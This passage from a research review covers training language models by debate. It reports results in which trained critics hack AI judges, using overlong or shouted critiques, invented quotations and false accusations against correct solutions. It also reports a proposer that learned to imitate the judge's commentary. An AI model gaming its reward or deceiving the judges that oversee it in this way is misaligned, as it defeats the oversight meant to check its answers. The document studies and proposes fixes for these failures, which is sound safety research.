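A debater's win rate against itself doesn't show whether it is improving, as *SPIRAL* also found. Kenton and colleagues therefore used cross-play, matching proposers with critics from the same point in training and from points 5% of the run earlier and later. Later proposers did better against the same critic for roughly the first 40% of training, and later critics did better against the same proposer for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither side improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. The proposer's accuracy on new problems levelled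 off at about the same time.

A model can keep beating versions close to it in training and still be going in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The proposer's gains were at least partly real, because its accuracy on new problems also rose. There is no such check for the critic, which may have replaced one trick with another. The later results make a fast cycle less likely, because it would have kept producing new winners.

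Even so, a stable win rate need not mean optimal play. Neighbouring versions of KataGo all misjudged rings of stones, and matches between them never exposed the flaw. Kenton and colleagues compared the debaters with their own earlier and later versions, and did not report training a new opponent to attack the finished proposer. It is therefore unknown how far the debaters were from optimal play.

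### Why the critic needed a word limit

All these results depend on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words for each critique, with a penalty for exceeding it. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, apparently because the judge favored longer critiques. The proposer's accuracy collapsed during training, according to the DeepMind team's announcement of the work. If the critic wins whatever the proposer writes, a correct solution gets hardly more reward than a wrong one, so the proposer learns little.

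Kenton and colleagues conclude that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless the rules restrict the players. A word limit on critiques applied only to the text the judge saw, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. Even short critiques contained bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a catastrophic flaw. Critiques limited to 150 words were the most aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. A subtle error may also take more than 150 words to explain, in which case the critic will lose to a wrong solution.

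The critic's instructions mattered much less than its reward. One version of the instructions told it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic told to attack. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

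In the announcement, the team accepts in principle that the critic may be dishonest. After training, a user would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic's sole purpose is to improve that answer. The team compares it to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the facts. This aim is narrower than that of Irving and colleagues, who hoped that both debaters would be honest. In their game, two honest debaters could give the same answer, whereas here the critic can beat a correct solution only by misleading the judge.

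### What explains the different results

| | Arnesen and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Main judge | GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Task | Questions about a hidden story | Competition mathematics, mostly within the proposer's reach | Harder competition mathematics |
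| Who chose the answers | The researchers | The proposer | The proposer |
| Main restriction on speeches | Two per debater | 768 tokens each (very roughly 550 words) | 50 to 150 words for each critique |
| Accuracy of the debaters' own answers | Not at issue | Rose | Rose, then held |
| The judge during training | More accurate with better debaters | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Stable for much longer than without a critic |

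Both mathematics experiments made the proposer more accurate than training with the judge alone did, but they also produced critics that exploited the judge. Their results differ on whether the judge's verdicts remained reliable. The studies differ in too many ways to identify one cause, but the word limit must have contributed, because removing it was enough to let DeepMind's critic dominate.

The difficulty of the problems probably mattered too. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems, and that Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning to weaken it. If a proposer is right 90% of the time, a critic that wins only when the solution is wrong can win at most one debate in ten, so nearly all the remaining reward comes from misleading the judge. If the proposer is right only 60% of the time, there are four times as many real errors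 to find. Harder problems therefore give a critic more incentive to learn to find errors. This also implies that the incentive to mislead grows as the proposer improves.

The rise in accuracy that Wells and colleagues found is also harder to interpret because the proposer's reasoning was restricted. Some of the rise may have come from the proposer learning to fit a solution into the available space. In DeepMind's experiment, the proposer had more to learn about the problems themselves.

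A third difference is the quality of the judge. A judge that doesn't check the critic's claims can be persuaded as easily by a confident false accusation as by a true one. DeepMind's judge went through the solution and the critique step by step, while a weakened version of it was easy to sway. Elasky and colleagues found a similar split among models judging untrained debaters. Some models checked the critic's claims in nearly every verdict they got right. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, at least 67% of correct verdicts involved some checking when there was no critic, but at most 31% did when there was one.

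### Beyond mathematics

Mathematics suits these experiments because researchers can look up the answer to every problem afterwards. It may also make debate easier, because a critic can point to a line where the arithmetic fails and the judge can redo the sum. Kenton and colleagues expect plausible but unsound arguments to be harder to detect on questions of value or interpretation, where no similar check exists. But their task was harder than it needed to be, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. A solution with a bad step can still reach the right number, so even after finding a mistake, the judge might have to solve the problem itself.

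Experiments on factual questions give some reason for concern about AI judges. Carro and colleagues had groups of AI judges, all copies of the same model, discuss a debate about a scientific or technological development. Judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in groups of different models. These debaters and judges did not learn from the discussions, but training that rewarded such verdicts could reinforce the wrong answers.

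Earlier theory was mostly about who wins a debate before a known judge, and didn't cover how a model learns from debating. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, treat debate as a way of teaching a model from a judge's verdicts over many rounds. They prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what the model learns. They also show that, in some cases, a learner does best by using the judge in some way other than an adversarial debate.

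Nobody has yet published a similar training experiment on contested questions with human judges. DeepMind's team plans to extend the work to tasks without clear answers, and suggests using a more powerful model instead of an answer key to check the results. That would show whether the debaters had fooled the weaker judge, but would miss any mistake that the judge and the stronger model both accepted.

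The models in all these experiments were much weaker than the strongest models of December 2026. A stronger critic should find more real errors but also better tricks, while a stronger judge should see through more of those tricks, so it is hard to predict which effect would be larger. The DeepMind team doubts that a better judge would be enough. They suspect that a model trained hard enough against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it.

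## Whether a better opponent or different rules would help

In DeepMind's experiment, a training run without a word limit on the critic collapsed, while one with the limit worked. Results like this support a position between the optimism of 2018 and the objections to it. On this view, self-play is good at finding whatever behavior a game rewards, so researchers who want honest debaters should work on the game's design. Researchers disagree about whether the critic has to learn, and they have tested few of the possible changes to the rules.

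### Whether the critic needs training

If a critic that never learns does as well as one that improves alongside the proposer, only the proposer needs training. Training it alone would be simpler, and the critic could not learn tricks that exploit the judge.

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment examined this with a stand-in for training that needs less compute. The researchers had a model write many solutions and critiques, then selected the ones that did best with the judge, without adjusting the model's weights. In a small example with invented numbers, a question has three solutions and each solution has three critiques.

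1. The judge reads each solution with each of its critiques and gives a probability that the solution is correct.
2. For each solution, the critic draws two critiques at random (it may draw the same one twice) and uses the one that leaves the judge less convinced. It therefore uses the most damaging critique with probability 5/9, the middle one with probability 3/9 and the weakest with probability 1/9. The average of the judge's probabilities, weighted in this way, is the solution's value.
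3. The proposer draws two solutions in the same way and submits the one with the higher value.
4. The proposer's accuracy is the probability that the submitted solution is correct.

| Solution | Judge alone | After each of the three critiques | Value with one random critique | Value with the stronger of two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| B (wrong) | 0.85 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
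| C (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

A proposer that picks at random submits A a third of the time. If it picks by the judge's unaided opinion, A ranks last and its chance falls to 1/9. With one random critique, A ranks second and its chance returns to 3/9. With the stronger of two critiques, A ranks first and its chance rises to 5/9.

Selecting critiques can also backfire. Suppose one critique of A makes a convincing but false claim of a flaw, so that A's three scores are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. A then ranks first with random critiques but second with selected ones.

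In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question required more than 50,000 texts and cost about $500. The main judge was a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, which answered only yes or no. The 28 questions included programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. In the main comparisons, each side selected the best of ten.

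When the proposer faced the judge alone, selection raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, it made the judge more convinced but the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed that decline in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt results on the proofs. Arcadia Alignment also gave a lone proposer extra reasoning to match the length of the longest debates. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but not on the proofs.

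However, selecting the strongest critiques or rebuttals made no significant difference to accuracy compared with using unselected ones. This held on average across three judges, and again on questions chosen at random. The researchers still call the result inconclusive, because stricter selection bases their estimates on fewer critiques, and the noise could hide a small benefit.

The average also combines opposite effects. Selecting critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, mainly because the best critiques named an input on which the program would fail. On another problem, even the strongest critique named no such input, and selection lowered accuracy.

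One of the successful cases is less reassuring because the critique reached the right verdict through wrong arithmetic. The problem is to find the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a tree with $N$ arms of length $M$, starting at the centre. The proposed program used the formula $NM(NM+N-1)$, which fits the sample answer but is wrong in general. With two arms of length one, it gives 6. The correct answer is 5: one step to an end, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other end. A weak critique tried this case, miscalculated the answer as 6 and concluded that the formula fitted, which left the judge's probability that the program was correct at 0.59. A strong critique tried the same case, miscalculated the answer as 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's probability fell to 0. Selection had favored the strong critique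 for convincing the judge, and the judge did not catch the bad arithmetic.

A follow-up comment on the results compares averaging the judge's opinion over all the extra critiques with picking the most damaging one. Averaging helped a lot, while picking helped little except on programming problems with rebuttals. The main results already average over many critiques of each solution, so the unselected critic was a stronger opponent than it sounds.

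*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reaches the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used existing models as frozen critics while the proposer learned. The results were similar to or worse than training with the judge alone, and they concluded that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. They report these runs in one sentence without figures, so this is weak evidence too.

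The two findings may be compatible, because selection can change a proposer's output much less than training can. Picking the best of ten solutions makes any given solution at most ten times as likely, so a trick that appears in one solution in a thousand would appear in at most one in a hundred of those picked. Training has no such limit, and in DeepMind's experiment the proposer without a critic learned to imitate the judge's commentary in nearly all its solutions. A fixed critic may cope with the errors a proposer already makes, but not with tricks that training later makes common.

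Selection also starts afresh with every question. Training changes the model's weights, so the model can reuse a trick it learned on one question when it answers others, and a critic can learn to recognise the trick and point it out wherever it recurs. Arcadia Alignment's method rules out both kinds of learning, as the researchers acknowledge.

The strength of the frozen critic may also matter. In Arcadia Alignment's main comparisons, the critic was the same model as the proposer and neither changed, so the critic never fell behind. DeepMind's proposer improved during training, and a critic that could find most of its early errors might have missed the later ones. A frozen critic much stronger than the proposer might avoid this, but no such critic exists for a company's strongest model.

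To settle the question, researchers could train the same proposer with the same judge against three different critics: a frozen copy of the proposer's starting model, a much stronger frozen model, and a critic that learns. They would need to run each version several times. If the frozen copy works at first but fails once the proposer has learned new tricks, the amount of training explains the disagreement. If only the stronger frozen model keeps working, the critic's ability explains it. If the frozen copy does as well as the learning critic until training ends, the critic doesn't need self-play. They could also train a new critic to attack each finished proposer, as researchers did with KataGo. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its method with full training runs.

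### Rules borrowed from games

Irving and colleagues had already suggested several rule changes in 2018, some of them taken from board games. One is an equivalent of komi, the 6.5 points that the second player receives in Go to make up for moving second. Researchers would subtract the last speaker's average advantage from that speaker's score, which works only if the judge gives a graded score instead of naming a winner.

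Deducting a fixed amount from every final speaker's score would make the contest fairer but would not make the debaters more honest. If the reward is the judge's confidence, the deduction does not change which speech earns the most, so a critic that gains by saving a false accusation for the end still gains just as much. Komi affects play in Go because it changes the score needed to win.

Irving and colleagues also suggest holding two debates on each question, with the speaking order reversed in the second, and asking the judge who did better overall. This cancels the advantage of position but gives the judge twice as much to read. Each debater can still use last-minute tricks in the debate where it speaks last. The method also does not suit debates between a proposer and a critic, because the critic needs a solution to criticise before it can speak.

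Simultaneous statements would give neither debater the last word, but they add hidden information. Wells and colleagues suggest making only the final statements simultaneous, to stop critics from saving their attack for the end. The proposer still could not answer an accusation that first appears in the critic's final statement, so the rule would probably also require a ban on new claims at that stage, like the ban on new evidence in the closing speeches of Liu and colleagues' debates.

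Wells and colleagues also suggest a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Suppose that a false accusation wins 30% of debates and the proposer exposes it in another 20%. If a win is worth one point and exposure costs two, a false accusation earns

$$0.3 - 2\times 0.2 = -0.1$$

on average, so the critic does better to concede and earn nothing. But the judge decides what counts as exposure. If the proposer can also talk the judge into punishing 20% of true criticisms, a critic will keep quiet about any real error that it expects to win with less than 40% of the time. Wells and colleagues are themselves unsure whether such repairs lead to a robust game or just uncover subtler failures.

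The rules could also let the critic accept a correct solution without losing. Kenton and colleagues tried debates that could end in a draw, but in preliminary runs these did no better than training with the judge alone.

Graded scores address a different problem, which is that a losing debater has a reason to gamble. Suppose a careful reply leaves the judge 40% confident in Alice's answer. A misleading reply has a 30% chance of raising that confidence to 90% and a 70% chance of lowering it to 10%, for an average of 34%. If the judge only names the side it finds more likely, the careful reply always loses and the misleading one wins 30% of the time. If Alice's reward is the judge's confidence, the careful reply has the higher expected reward, 40% rather than 34%.

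DeepMind's experiment used a form of graded scoring in which each debater received its share of the judge's eight votes. Against the weakened judge, the critic still learned to invent quotations. Graded scoring discourages a gamble only if it lowers the debater's average score, and inventing quotations presumably raised it.

The most ambitious suggestion is to let each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it produces a statement. Irving and colleagues argue that this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Bob might see that Alice does not believe her claim and still be unable to convince the judge. They add that training must treat the activations Alice has already produced as fixed, or she could learn to shape them to manipulate Bob. The suggestion also assumes that Bob can interpret Alice's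 activations, which is more plausible if both debaters are copies of one model.

Irving and colleagues also considered using a different debater for every step, so that nobody has a reason to defend an earlier speaker's lie. The judge would then have to score each statement separately, which is harder than judging a whole debate, just as judging a single move in Go is harder than judging a whole game.

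### Training the judge

In 2026, researchers repeated the 2018 image experiment but let the judge learn, which the rules of a game do not allow. They divided each image into 36 cells, and the judge saw four. As before, the players searched for the best cells to show and did not learn. The new experiment used six sets of images, including MNIST, and compared debate with a consultant who chose all four cells.

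The first judge had learned only from random cells and then stayed fixed. Consultancy became less accurate as the consultant searched harder, losing 3 to 23 percentage points depending on the images. Debate's accuracy hardly changed, and with players at full strength it beat consultancy by 5 to 23 points. But debate did little better than averaging the judge's opinion over every possible set of four cells, which involves no selection of evidence. The opponent protected the judge from misleading evidence but added little else.

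The researchers then trained judges on the cells that the players actually chose. On MNIST, when the judge was also given the digit the first player claimed, the consultant's answers were 94.4% accurate. With debate, accuracy was 93.4% to 94.1% when each side showed its two cells together, and about 88% to 89% when they alternated single cells. So an opponent no longer improved accuracy once the judge had learned how players select evidence. This does not carry over directly to hard questions, because the judges learned from correct labels, and debate is supposed to work without them. The opponent's reasoning also has little chance to help with images, since the players only point at cells.

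The experiment also exposed a flaw in a rule that seemed sensible. The researchers made the critic commit to its own answer straight after the proposer, to stop it from attacking everything without penalty. But the critic often chose the same answer, and both players then scored zero whatever cells they revealed, so neither had any reason to reveal useful ones. A judge given only the revealed cells was right about 58% of the time on MNIST, slightly less often than with random cells. The rule mainly harmed the evidence, since the proposer's own answers remained about 89% to 94% accurate.

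When the critic named its answer only after all the cells were visible, the same kind of judge was right 88% of the time in the two-turn version. The judge was right 92% of the time with a critic that never had to name an answer. The flaw matters for the original debate game, which also lets both debaters give the same answer.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a design in response to the obfuscated arguments problem. Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, and no longer has to find the false part. Suppose Alice says that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody can find its factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into four ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly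 one of these claims is false, so Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice picks a claim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits the claim into smaller ones, for which he gives new estimates. She gains if these contradict his earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction. At the last step, the judge's own answer replaces the new estimates. Since Alice cannot find the factor either, she does no better than chance.

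Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average profit close to zero without vastly more computation than she uses, provided that each claim splits into only a few parts. The computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of parts. An honest Alice can secure a small positive reward against any Bob, because later steps carry larger rewards and false estimates eventually conflict with the judge's answer. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob then finds his best response, so training would have to let Bob find a new best response whenever Alice changes her strategy. Players of limited ability could reach this equilibrium in principle, but the proof does not show that training will get them there. Honest Alice also needs an argument that small errors cannot overturn. In a comment on the proposal, Beth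 Barnes points out that this excludes any proof in which every step has to hold. The first version of the main theorem defined this requirement incorrectly, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train models on this game. The prover and estimator both started from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, tiny by current standards, and debated answers to reading-comprehension questions. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The estimator learned in every round by comparing its probabilities with the larger models' answers. The prover learned only in every fifth round, so the prover had at most 20 updates.

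Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no clear trend. The prover's behaviour barely changed from the original model's, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate from the three-billion model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

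Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say the failure does not refute the protocol. They are right to be cautious, because the experiment hardly tested the incentives. A prover that cannot break a question into relevant parts is not yet playing the game, like a Go program that makes illegal moves. The debates were also too short for Alice to hide an error deep in an argument, which is the problem the protocol is meant to solve. And the estimator learned from the larger models' answers instead of from winning and losing, so the two sides were not playing the zero-sum game the theorem describes.

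The result does point to a practical difficulty. The reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest prover shrinks with every additional step. Let $\rho$ be the factor by which errors in the parts can grow in the whole, and $d$ the depth of the debate. The guaranteed reward is then

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

on a scale where the last step is worth at most 1. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of a claim that two thirds of drug studies support, $\rho$ is 4. With a depth of three, the guarantee is only 1/256. Noise in the judge's answers could easily drown out a signal that small, even with much more capable models.

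Brown-Cohen and Irving had themselves warned that the protocol as written might be too restrictive for practical training. Guan and Hou recommend building up to it in stages. Researchers would first check that the judge's answers are consistent, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, and only then let both sides learn together.
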